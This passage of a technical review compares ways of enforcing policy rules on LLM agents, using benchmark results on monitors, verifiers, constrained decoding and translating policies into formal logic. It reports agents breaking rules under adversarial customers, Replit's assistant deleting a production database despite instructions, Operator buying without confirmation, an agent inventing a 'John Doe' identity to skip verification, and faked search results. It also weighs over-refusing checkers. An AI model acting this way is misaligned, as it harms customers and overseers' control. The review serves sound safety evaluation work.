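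OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results have a similar limit. The best models complete about 80% of the benchmark's revised airline tasks. A run can fail without breaking the policy, for example if the agent tells the customer the wrong total. An agent that refuses everything also passes the tasks where refusing is correct.

### The average run and the worst run

Averages like these are the right measure for some uses. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but not for an agent that works alone. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent.

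GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 out of 1 looks reassuring because violations were rare, but the average violation was worse than medium. The score is one minus the product of the share of runs with a violation, 0.064, and the average severity of those violations, 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. With so few violations in the sample, the severity figure is uncertain.

Testing can't easily rule out rare failures. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ in each run, the probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

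$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if an agent breaks no rules in any of them, its true violation rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty is greater still because repeated runs of the same task resemble each other. To show at the same confidence that violations occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without a violation, repeated for each new model. A gate with the right rule and the right data blocks the violation regardless of which model is used.

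Severe failures have also happened outside tests. Rabanser and colleagues note that in 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both companies' agents have improved since, but a rule requiring approval for such actions is short and easy to enforce.

Averages are least informative about customers who want the agent to break its rules, because these customers can keep trying. OpenRouter shows two runs in which GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, received the same request for a ticket cancellation that the policy did not allow. It refused in one run and cancelled the booking in the other. If a model gives in one time in twenty, a customer who starts twenty separate conversations has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

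Hardly any evidence exists on how the newest models handle adversarial customers. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study. *PolicyGuide* (2026) names CRAFT as a benchmark with such customers, but nobody appears to have published CRAFT results for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is the Agent-C study, where unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in most adversarial retail cases but in few ordinary ones.

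Research on a different kind of attack suggests that models differ greatly in how well they resist misuse. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, measured the cost of making a model help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Developers train heavily against such misuse, so even the best results may not carry over to enforcing a shop's refund policy.

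### An experiment across model generations

The disagreement is about a trend, so a comparison on one model can't settle it. A suitable experiment would apply one set of rules in four ways to each of several model generations: in the prompt alone, in a scaffold written in code, through a gate, and through a decoding monitor. All four agents would get the same policy text, tools and budget. Half of the simulated customers would be ordinary, and half would try to get around the rules. A checker that none of the enforcement methods uses would examine the complete traces, because the final state of a database doesn't show the order of steps.

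The models would have to be successive open-weight releases, because the decoding monitor needs control over tokens. Closed models could run only the other three methods. Brilliantov and colleagues' study is a good template because it held the model and time budget fixed and compared the methods task by task. Its runs took 24 hours each, but customer service tasks are cheap. OpenRouter lists an average of 22 cents per airline task for Qwen3.5 397B. At that price, four generations, four methods and five runs of 100 tasks would cost about $1,760, plus the hardware for the monitor and the work of writing the rules.

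MENTOR's results, from the previous section, give limited evidence that a gate will help less as models improve. On the bank tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks completed in all five runs by 43 points with Qwen3 but only 8 with Qwen3.6. On the healthcare tasks, the gain fell from 69 points to 5. If the gate's benefit also shrank for rule violations and with hostile customers, most developers could rely on the prompt and keep enforcement for the few actions they can't undo. If it shrank only with ordinary customers, any agent that serves the public would still need a gate.

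## Whether forced structure harms the answer

On every office task, MENTOR's agents did worse with a token mask than with a gate, so constraining the text may itself harm the answer. A mask can change which valid text the model writes, and a strict format can leave the model no room to reason. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly on single answers rather than agents.

### Why a mask distorts the model's choice

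Suppose a model starts its text with token A with probability 0.9 and with token B with probability 0.1. If it starts with A, it goes on to finish with valid text only 1% of the time. If it starts with B, it does so 90% of the time. One way to get valid text is to let the model write freely many times and keep only the valid results. A mask gives a very different mixture:

| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of the valid texts | Share under a mask |
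|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

The mask checks only whether a token can still lead to some valid text. If tokens A and B both can, and the model picks A 90% of the time, the mask removes neither and leaves that preference unchanged. After the model picks A, later masks force the text into one of A's few valid continuations, even if the model gives them all a very low probability.

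In general, let $h(v)$ be the probability that the model, left alone, finishes with valid text after writing token $v$. The model's own distribution over valid texts gives

$$p(v \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(v)\,h(v)}{\sum_w p(w)\,h(w)}$$

whereas the mask treats $h(v)$ as 1 for every permitted token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that standard masking samples from this second, local distribution. The two agree only if every permitted token has the same chance of a valid ending. Crouse and colleagues' monitor has the same bias, because cutting and retrying with random sampling leads to the same choice of labels as a mask.

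In an example from *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), no word may have more than five letters, and the model has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every token so far was permitted, but the sentence now has no sensible continuation.

Removing the bias that masking introduces doesn't always improve the answer. Suppose A begins a call to the right tool, whose arguments the model nearly always formats badly, and B begins a call to the wrong tool, which has simple arguments. Sampling from the model's distribution over valid texts then gives the wrong tool 91% of the time, whereas masking keeps the model's first choice, the right tool, and repairs the formatting.

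The unbiased distribution is an even less attractive goal for long agent runs. If a model breaks the format in one loop out of ten, a run that continues for five more loops stays valid with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, while a run that answers immediately is almost always valid. Keeping only valid runs would therefore favour those that stop searching early.

### What a correction costs

Rejection sampling is the simplest correction. The program lets the model write a complete text, discards it if it is invalid and tries again. The result is exact. However, if a text is valid with probability $Z$, this takes $1/Z$ attempts on average, or about ten in the example above. For an agent, each attempt would be a whole run, including any payments the agent made.

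Resampling works on partial texts instead. The program generates, say, 100 texts in parallel under the mask. In the example, about 90 start with A and 10 with B. Suppose the next mask leaves 1% of the model's probability after A and 90% after B. The program weights each text by this remaining probability, so the A texts weigh 0.9 in total and the B texts 9. It then draws 100 texts from this set in proportion to their weights, and about 91 of them start with B. With ten texts, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, in which case weighting cannot recover it.

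The program also needs the remaining probability at every step, which normally requires checking the whole vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues avoid this by drawing a token, checking it, and excluding it from the next draw if it is forbidden. The number of rejected tokens and their total probability give an unbiased estimate of the weight. Better models need fewer checks because they propose fewer forbidden tokens.

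Lookahead methods estimate $h(v)$, how likely token $v$ is to lead to a valid text, before choosing a token. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical model to imitate the LLM and uses it to make this estimate. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an even smaller model on the state of the grammar engine, which the engine has to track anyway.

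| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Plain mask | 1.08 times the time of free generation |
| Mask that also counts the remaining tokens (Dang and colleagues) | 1.10 times |
| Lookahead with an imitation of the LLM (Dang and colleagues) | 3.1 to 10.2 times, plus about 2 to 5 GPU hours of preparation |
| Lookahead from the grammar engine's state (Özgü and colleagues) | About the same time per text as a mask, plus 1,000 sample texts and up to five minutes of training per grammar |
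| ASAp, which learns to avoid dead ends from earlier texts | 16.6 seconds per text, against 3.0 with a mask |

The gain in correct answers has been small so far. On 1,000 function-calling tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, generating 16 texts in parallel, Dang and colleagues got 69.7% of the calls right with a plain mask and 71.6% with the most compute-intensive lookahead. Özgü and colleagues brought the output four to five times closer to the model's own distribution over valid texts on a set of small formal grammars, but they did not measure whether the answers were correct.

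The token-counting mask may be the most useful of these for agents. It blocks any token after which the text could no longer be completed within the token budget. When four texts were generated in parallel, plain masking produced complete, valid JSON calls in 95% of cases, and the token-counting mask did so in 100%. Such a mask would force an agent to leave its search loop before its budget ran out.

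*GrammarRL* (2026) moves the correction into training. The model generates text under the grammar and receives a reward for the complete text, so it can learn to avoid first tokens that lead to bad endings.

### Strict formats and reasoning

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason worse when they must answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats cause larger losses. The distortion from masks could explain this, but so could the change to the prompt when it requests a format.

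Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two. They gave six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in one of four formats:

| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
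| Format requested and enforced with a mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss came from the prompt, and the mask added only 1.6 points to it. When a model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second call, accuracy was 6.8 points higher on average than with the single call.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost as well when the prompt asked for a format as when it did not. But when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points because it wrote placeholders instead of solutions. This did not happen with JSON, so its training probably covered only JSON grammars.

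Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, blames the size of the schema and the limits of the model. Fan gave models 100 hard competition maths problems and a long JSON schema with fields for the known values, the approach, every step and its verification. As a control, another prompt asked for the same information in ordinary prose. The prompt requested the JSON, and no mask enforced it:

| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
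|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% | 56.7% |

The last column comes from a separate batch of runs, so small differences from the other columns are not very informative. Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that hit the token limit before reaching an answer. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit.

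Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's test but none in Lee and colleagues' test. The two studies used different maths problems and different schemas. Lee and colleagues' schema had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, so the model could reason at length inside the JSON. A developer can therefore probably avoid most of the damage by keeping the schema short and putting a free-text field before the answer.

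Strong models can still lose accuracy on problems near their limits. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, but the difference was only seven answers out of 133. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues, which found that the format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### CRANE: reason freely, then constrain

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, offer a theoretical reason for the loss. If the question is whether a path connects two points in a network, and the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token. They prove that a model with a fixed number of layers can then solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, and complexity theorists believe that finding paths is not among them. If the grammar permits reasoning text before the answer, the model regains its full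 power. The limit comes from the lack of room for reasoning, so it would hold even for a decoder without sampling bias.

CRANE therefore applies the grammar only between two delimiters, much as XGrammar-2 does with its marker strings. Each delimiter is a pair of angle brackets, and the prompt instructs the model to put its formulas between the delimiters.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with variables instead of numbers, where the answer is a formula. They used greedy decoding and nine open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters:

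| Model | Only a formula, with a mask | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| QwQ 32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| Average of all nine | 28% | 32% | 37% |

Free reasoning added about 3 points on average, and masking the formulas added another 5. The second gain is plausible because 5% to 18% of the formulas written without a mask were malformed. This design can't show that a mask harms a model that has been allowed to reason freely first.

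A second test, on FOLIO, supports this reading. Models had to translate reasoning problems into formal logic, and plain constrained decoding beat free reasoning with all three models, for example by 39.4% to 32.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. The grammar allowed comments, so the constrained models could still reason in them.

### Constrained calls to web services

Tool arguments differ from maths solutions because the tool's specification already fixes most of their form. In July 2026, Maninger and colleagues studied them by having 24 open-weight coding models, from half a billion to 70 billion parameters, write JavaScript that calls web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. The researchers turned each service's official description into patterns for addresses, methods and parameters, which the mask enforced. The test included 395 synthetic tasks and 28 tasks from real code on GitHub.

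| Synthetic tasks, average over models | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, model writes the whole call | 13% | 28% |
| Correct, model fills in the arguments only | 26% | 57% |
| Calls to addresses that don't exist | 31% | 0% |
| Calls with parameters that don't exist | 39% | 0% |

The paper reports average relative gains of 209% and 143%. These are larger than the table suggests, presumably because they average each model's own gain and the weakest models improved most. Every model improved on the synthetic tasks. Code Llama 70B went from 30% to 50% on whole calls, close to the 58% that GPT-4o reached without constraints.

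The mask also lowered the share of runnable calls among models that could produce running code at all, from 92% to 81% for whole calls and from 98% to 85% for arguments. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the distorted probabilities may be the cause. Their patterns also accept only one of the several ways to write a call in JavaScript, so a model that usually writes calls another way has to use an unfamiliar style.

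On the 28 real tasks, six of 23 models got fewer whole calls right with the mask, and the smallest model lost 82% of its correct answers. Maninger and colleagues still recommend constrained decoding "unconditionally" for such tasks. The averages support them, but 28 tasks is a small sample, so a developer should test their own model first. The mask also cut generation speed from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, but the prototype was unoptimised, and engines such as XGrammar avoid nearly all of that slowdown.

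These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones have much less to gain from repaired syntax. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that the effect of constraints also depends on whether the grammar matches the target language. Constraints with a matching grammar helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. A mismatched grammar hurt the small models most, and they often ran out of time or tokens.

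### What carries over to agents

An agent specification like the one for ReAct already follows the structure CRANE recommends. The model writes its thoughts freely, and the software constrains only the labels, the tool names and perhaps the arguments. The large losses in the maths experiments came from formats that constrained the reasoning itself, so they are weak evidence of harm to such an agent, but they do apply to a specification that goes directly from Question to Answer.

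The loss caused by the prompt affects every way of running an agent, since a ReAct agent without enforcement also has to follow a format that its prompt describes. Comparing a monitored agent with a model that answers in ordinary prose would therefore attribute to the monitor a loss that the labels cause by themselves.

A mask can do much more damage if it is applied to the wrong part of the run. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found that several open-weight agents stopped calling tools as soon as their final answers had to fit a JSON schema. The serving software applied the schema to the whole reply. In the Qwen models' format, a tool call opens with an angle bracket, and the schema's state machine didn't permit that character in any of the states the researchers inspected. The agents could still produce valid JSON but could no longer search, and one filled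 a field with the words "Simulated Web Search Results".

The remedy was to let the agent call its tools first and apply the schema only in a second pass. A state machine for the whole run avoids the problem by giving each state its own restrictions, but the problem returns if the developer forgets a state.

Filtering an argument and forcing a label also have different risks. A mask that turns "two" passengers into 2 doesn't change which flight the model books. Li and colleagues' tests of XGrammar-2, in which masks greatly increased the number of correct tool calls, support this kind of constraint. But a mask that forces a label can override the model's choice of what to do next. The ReAct machine permits only Action after a Thought, so a model that has just worked out the answer still has to name a tool. In the Milhouse run, that would add one unnecessary search. If an agent's only remaining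 tool pays refunds, the forced call could cost money.

In an extreme case from Fan's results, GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the maths problems with free reasoning, 57% when it could choose whether to submit its answer through a tool, and 10% when it was forced to call the tool. When forced, it stopped writing any reasoning before the call, so the test doesn't separate the effect of forcing the call from the effect of losing the reasoning. An agent that must write its reasoning before acting should lose much less accuracy.

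*Repair, Not Improvement* isolates the decision better. Its models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, saw a request and ten tools, and had to name the right tool or answer "None". Half of the 400 requests had no suitable tool. The mask permitted all ten names and "None", so the models could always decline. Against free generation, this is how the scores changed in English:

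| Model | Correctly declined | Right tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −29.5 points | +17.0 points |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −26.5 points | +11.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B | −8.8 points | +59.6 points |

The mask made the answers readable, but it also made the models more likely to act. For the two smaller models, most of the loss came from the mask, not from cutting the answer off after one line. The loss shrank as the models got larger, so it may be small in the models developers use for agents today.

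The same paper also analysed how the harm depended on the amount of probability that the mask removed. Below about 48%, the amount removed had no bearing on whether the mask spoiled an answer, but above that the harm grew steeply. In the earlier example with "Action", "Thought" and "Final", the mask removed 60%, which is above the threshold. The threshold comes from small models and an unplanned analysis, but a decoding monitor could easily record the probability removed at every label.

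### How to measure the harm in long runs

Final scores alone would hide the mask's effect, because a good agent already conforms at most steps, so the mask changes nothing there. In a simulator that can save and restore its state, a researcher could copy the run at each step where the mask changes the label and continue it twice, once with the imposed label and once with the label the model would have produced without the mask. An evaluator without access to the specification would then judge whether each copy completed the task.

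If the two copies end differently in 10% of cases, a developer would need about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points in completed tasks. A rule that matters for safety may justify a loss of that size, but the developer would at least know how large the loss is.

The same set-up could test arguments separately, by masking only the tool's inputs in some runs and only the labels in others.

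Researchers would have to report the results by length of run. If each forced label lowered an agent's chance of success by 1%, three labels would lower it by about 3% and thirty by 26%. Forced labels could also raise the chance of success, since a forced check may rescue a run that was about to fail. The experiments so far can't settle this, because nearly all stop after one answer or one call.

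## What conformance to a specification is worth

Even if a monitor enforces its specification perfectly and does no harm to the model's answers, the agent can still fail the customer, either because it follows every rule without finishing the task or because the rules don't express what their author meant. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that every agent under Agent-C conformed in 100% of runs but completed only 35% to 80% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model and the domain.

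### Counting safe successes

The safe success rate combines both requirements in one number. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define it for *n* runs as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(1 - v_i)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if run *i* completes its task and 0 otherwise, and $v_i$ is 1 if the run breaks at least one rule. Subtracting this from the ordinary success rate gives the unsafe success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule.

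The success and conformance rates alone don't determine the safe success rate, which is the share of runs that both complete the task and conform. If an agent completes a share $S$ of its tasks and conforms in a share $C$ of its runs, its safe success rate lies between $S + C - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of $S$ and $C$. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of Princeton's airline tasks and broke no rule in 93.6% of runs, so its safe success rate is between 73.1% and 79.5%. For an agent that scores 60% on both measures, the range is 20% to 60%.

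A similar trade-off exists for single actions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies a program that checks an agent's actions before they run, and scores it on two scales. Applicability is the share of all proposed actions that are correct and that the checker lets through. Safety is one minus the share of wrong actions among those it lets through. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 90 are correct:

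| Checker | Correct actions let through | Wrong actions let through | Applicability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | No failures |
| Strict | 60 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Lenient | 88 | 4 | 88% | 96% |

A developer can set a minimum safety level and then pick the checker with the highest applicability among those that meet it. Refusing a valid action is usually easier to repair than running an invalid one. But false alarms can be common. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that catch most attacks but also raise an alarm in 29.3% of harmless runs.

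### The study behind the "verifier tax"

Dantas and colleagues report that, in a study by Sah and colleagues, a verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions on τ-bench, but the safe success rate was under 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their review and explain that the agents found other unsafe routes. The original study is less damaging to the case for enforcement than their summary suggests.

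Sah and colleagues used the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench and two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three agents, each of which had the company's policy in its prompt:

- The first calls its tools directly, without a check.
- The second, called Triad, uses the same model in three roles. A planner proposes the next step, an actor writes the tool call or reply, and a verifier approves or rejects it.
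- The third, Triad-Safety, also puts explicit policy rules into the verifier's instructions.

When the verifier rejects an action, the actor receives the reason and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the software accepts the last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. Each agent did every task three times, for 2,970 runs in all.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, Triad-Safety | Completed safely, Triad-Safety |
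|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was below 5% before Sah and colleagues added a verifier, and adding one didn't lower it in any of the four settings. The study shows that a verifier was not enough to fix two weak agents. It provides no evidence that enforcement lowers the safe success rate, although Dantas and colleagues list the finding under the heading "Enforcement reduces SSR".

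Sah and colleagues call the extra conversation and computation the "verifier tax". Agents with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest agent, which also lacked a planner. Part of the increase comes from the planner, so checking alone adds less.

The verifier stopped 94% of the forbidden proposals that GPT-OSS-20B made on the retail tasks. Yet an auditing script found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail runs. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the first leaves out most of these identifiers.

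### Why the agents broke the rules anyway

The agent has to identify the customer before it can help, and it can easily get past this step by inventing an identity. In one retail task, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the test environment accepted the placeholder, and the agent completed the task. The benchmark counted this as a success, although the agent had never identified the customer.

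This agent had no verifier, so it didn't take the shortcut in response to a block. A verifier would probably have allowed the lookup anyway, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. That instruction is sensible, since an agent can't identify anyone without such a search, but it means the verifier checked whether the agent had looked up an identity, not where the name and zip code came from.

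Dantas and colleagues write that the monitor blocked the invented identifiers and that the agents kept trying new ones, but the original paper mostly describes agents that stalled. In nearly 85% of interventions, the actor found no safe alternative and either looped or made no progress until it ran out of turns. Extra attempts would not have helped much, because over 95% of the rejections were followed by an action that the verifier accepted, and in the 28 runs with three rejections in a row, the verifier gave the same reason each time.

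An agent could recover after a rejected action. When an airline agent tried to change a booking without an identity check, the rejection named the missing step. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and zip code, and completed the task safely.

Dantas and colleagues suggest a reason why blocks might do lasting harm. A model rarely sees refused actions in training, so a block puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it makes more mistakes, which lead to further unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1% of familiar steps. Over 20 steps, that is 0.2 mistakes on average. If the first mistake caused it to fail at every later step as well, the average would be about 2. In general, the number of mistakes could grow with the square of the run's length instead of in proportion to it. No study in their review tests this explanation, and Sah and colleagues'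 data give it limited support:

| Runs with a verifier | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No errors and no rejections | 21.3% |
| At least one rejection | 18.7% |
| At least one error from a tool, such as a malformed call | 13.1% |
| Both | 7.7% |

A rejection alone was associated with a drop of 2.6 points, and a tool error with a drop of 8 points. Harder tasks probably cause more rejections and tool errors, so even these drops may overstate the harm.

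### What differs where enforcement helped

On the same τ-bench tasks, Agent-C raised the safe success rate of models of similar size. The Agent-C study also tested DynaGuard's LLM judge. These are the safe success rates for the two smaller models:

| Model and tasks | No enforcement | DynaGuard | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, retail | 17.45% | 8.41% | 52.77% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 11.30% | 7.19% | 42.11% |
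| Qwen3-14B, airline | 14.67% | 23.97% | 35.17% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 12.00% | 16.79% | 39.27% |

On the retail tasks, DynaGuard raised conformance by more than 45 points for both models but lowered the safe success rate. Kamath and colleagues report that in the tea kettle exchange it rejected many calls but let the premature order lookup through. This is the clearest example of a real verifier tax in either study, and Agent-C avoided it with the same models and tasks, so the reliability of the check matters a great deal. Sah and colleagues' verifier was a small LLM, like DynaGuard's judge, while Agent-C compares the customer's ID with the order's owner in the database.

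The two studies also count different things as violations. Agent-C's rules let the agent look up any name and only restrict what it does afterwards. An agent that guesses "John Doe", gets an error and then asks the customer for a name therefore breaks no Agent-C rule, but Sah and colleagues' audit counts the guess as a violation. Their definition also covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". If the script applies this literally, even an order number supplied by the customer would be a violation, which might explain some of the very high rates.

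Feedback alone can't explain the difference, because Sah and colleagues' verifier returned its reason immediately, whereas Agent-C returned none until several attempts had failed. The content of the feedback may still matter, since the MENTOR gate from the earlier comparison also suggested a permitted next call, and its agents completed more tasks.

The models also limited the results. GLM-4-9B completed only 4.9% of the retail tasks without a verifier, so there were few successful runs that a verifier could make safe. Sah and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter model to simulate the customer, while the Agent-C study used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weak simulated customer can withhold or garble information that the agent needs. An experiment could separate these causes by testing both kinds of check on the same agent, with the same rules and simulated customer.

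A system can also warn of a likely violation instead of blocking it. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns from earlier runs how likely a violation is to follow and warns before it happens. For household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. They suggest combining such warnings with hard blocks for severe violations, but no study in their review compares warnings with blocks on the same tasks.

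### From plain language to a formula

The second gap opens before the agent starts. Most policies exist in plain language, and a developer or a model has to translate them into formal rules. A translation can be wrong in several ways, which *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) separates for descriptions of planning problems. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, describes a starting situation and a goal, from which a planning program works out the steps. Suppose a person asks a robot to put the red block on the blue one:

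| Goal in the generated description | Can software parse it? | Can a planner solve it? | Does it mean what the person asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red on … (breaks off) | No | No | No |
| Red on blue and blue on red | Yes | No | No |
| Blue on red | Yes | Yes | No |
| Red on blue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software can catch the first two errors without knowing what the person wanted. The third produces a correct plan for the wrong tower.

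This third kind of error was very common in *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for such translations. GPT-4o produced valid descriptions 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% of all its descriptions were correct, so about three quarters of the valid ones described a different problem. Dantas and colleagues report that the best model with extra training for the task reached 34.2%.

These figures are only indirect evidence about rules for agents. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Planetarium covers just three artificial worlds, such as stacks of blocks. A planning problem also has to list every object and its position, whereas a temporal rule can be a single line. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues report valid syntax in over 90% of cases and correct meaning in 44.4% to 86.1%, depending on how the system resolves ambiguities. Even at 86.1%, a policy of ten rules would be entirely correct only 22%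 of the time, assuming errors are independent.

### SELP: a vote among formulas

Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, a robotics paper from 2025, reduce such errors by translating the same command many times. Their system works in four steps:

1. It replaces the names of places with letters, so that the translator needs to learn only the logic.
2. An LLM explains and rewords the command in 20 ways. A second model, trained on 22,662 pairs of sentences and formulas, writes ten formulas for each.
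3. Software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and picks a formula from the largest group.
4. The software compiles the formula into a state machine, which restricts the plan while another model writes it.

Grouping by equivalence matters because people and models can write the same rule in different ways. "Always not A" and "not eventually A" mean the same thing, but a vote that compared strings would count them as different rules.

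In one of the paper's examples, the command says that after visiting A, the robot must visit B in the next step. Most of the rewordings preserve this, but one turns it into a list: first visit A, then visit B. The two formulas disagree about some routes:

| Route | "Whenever you visit A, visit B next" | "Visit A, and visit B at some later point" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Permitted | Permitted |
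| A, C, B | Forbidden | Permitted |
| C, D | Permitted | Forbidden |

The first reading wins the vote. Under the second, the robot could have made a detour that the command forbids, and the state machine would have accepted it.

Voting works best if the errors are independent. If each translation is right with probability 0.6, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if a sentence leads the model to the same wrong reading 60% of the time, that reading will almost always win a vote among 101 translations.

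Voting raised the share of correct formulas from 88.4% to 98.0% on commands for a drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm. With 200 independent votes at these rates, a wrong formula would practically never win, so the remaining errors must come mostly from commands that the model repeatedly misread in the same way.

Wu and colleagues then compared complete plans on 500 tasks in each domain. The first figure in each cell is the share of plans that reached all the required places or moved all the blocks, and the second is the share that also followed the rules:

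| Method | Drone | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.2%, 37.6% | 66.0%, 30.8% |
| Safety Chip with GPT-4 | 91.8%, 84.4% | 86.2%, 73.2% |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 95.4%, 80.8% | 88.4%, 69.6% |
| SELP | 100%, 95.2% | 99.4%, 93.6% |

Constrained decoding raised both figures in both domains, so here enforcement helped the agent finish its tasks. However, a large part of SELP's lead came from its planner, which Wu and colleagues had also trained on tens of thousands of efficient plans. The setting also favours constraints, because the model writes the whole plan before the robot moves, so rejecting a step takes only computation.

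The 4.8% of drone plans that broke a rule most likely did so because their formulas didn't match the commands. The decoder follows its formula, and every plan visited all the required places.

The test commands were also unusually well suited to translation. Wu and colleagues generated formulas first, turned them into English and had GPT-4 reword the English, so each sentence had one correct formula. Accuracy was similar, about 96%, on two older datasets of sentences written by people, but their formulas were simpler. People who write real policies seldom have a formula in mind, and they may not have considered the case in which two readings of a policy would differ.

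In one of SELP's examples, whether a plan follows a rule depends on how the rule is read. A drone must visit all the rooms on two floors, but if it visits the green room, it may visit only one of two others, purple or blue. SELP's plan visits purple, then green, then blue. The plan satisfies SELP's formula, which restricts only the rooms visited after green, but it would violate the rule if the rule applied to the whole flight. The rest of the command rules out that stricter reading, because the drone has to visit all three rooms. A translator that handled each sentence separately could not use this to choose between the readings.

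### Rules that Claude wrote

The Agent-C study offers the best counter-evidence to the low translation scores. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules from the policy and tested them with Qwen3-8B as the agent. The agent reached 100% conformance and a safe success rate of 42.11%, the same as with the hand-written rules. They conclude that LLMs can make formal guarantees available to people who can't write the rules themselves.

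However, Claude had a lot of help. The policy is short and clear, and the prompt included a complete worked example that checks the customer's identity and the order's owner and status. The prompt also listed the eleven functions for reading stored data and explained when to use some of them. So people had already decided which facts the rules would need, which is a large part of writing a specification.

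The test also covered only ordinary retail customers. They mostly ask about their own accounts, so a missing security check would rarely affect the result. One of the rules that Kamath and colleagues print suggests that such a check was indeed missing. It concerns the tool that reads a customer's profile:

| | Hand-written rule | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must the agent have identified a customer first? | Yes | Yes |
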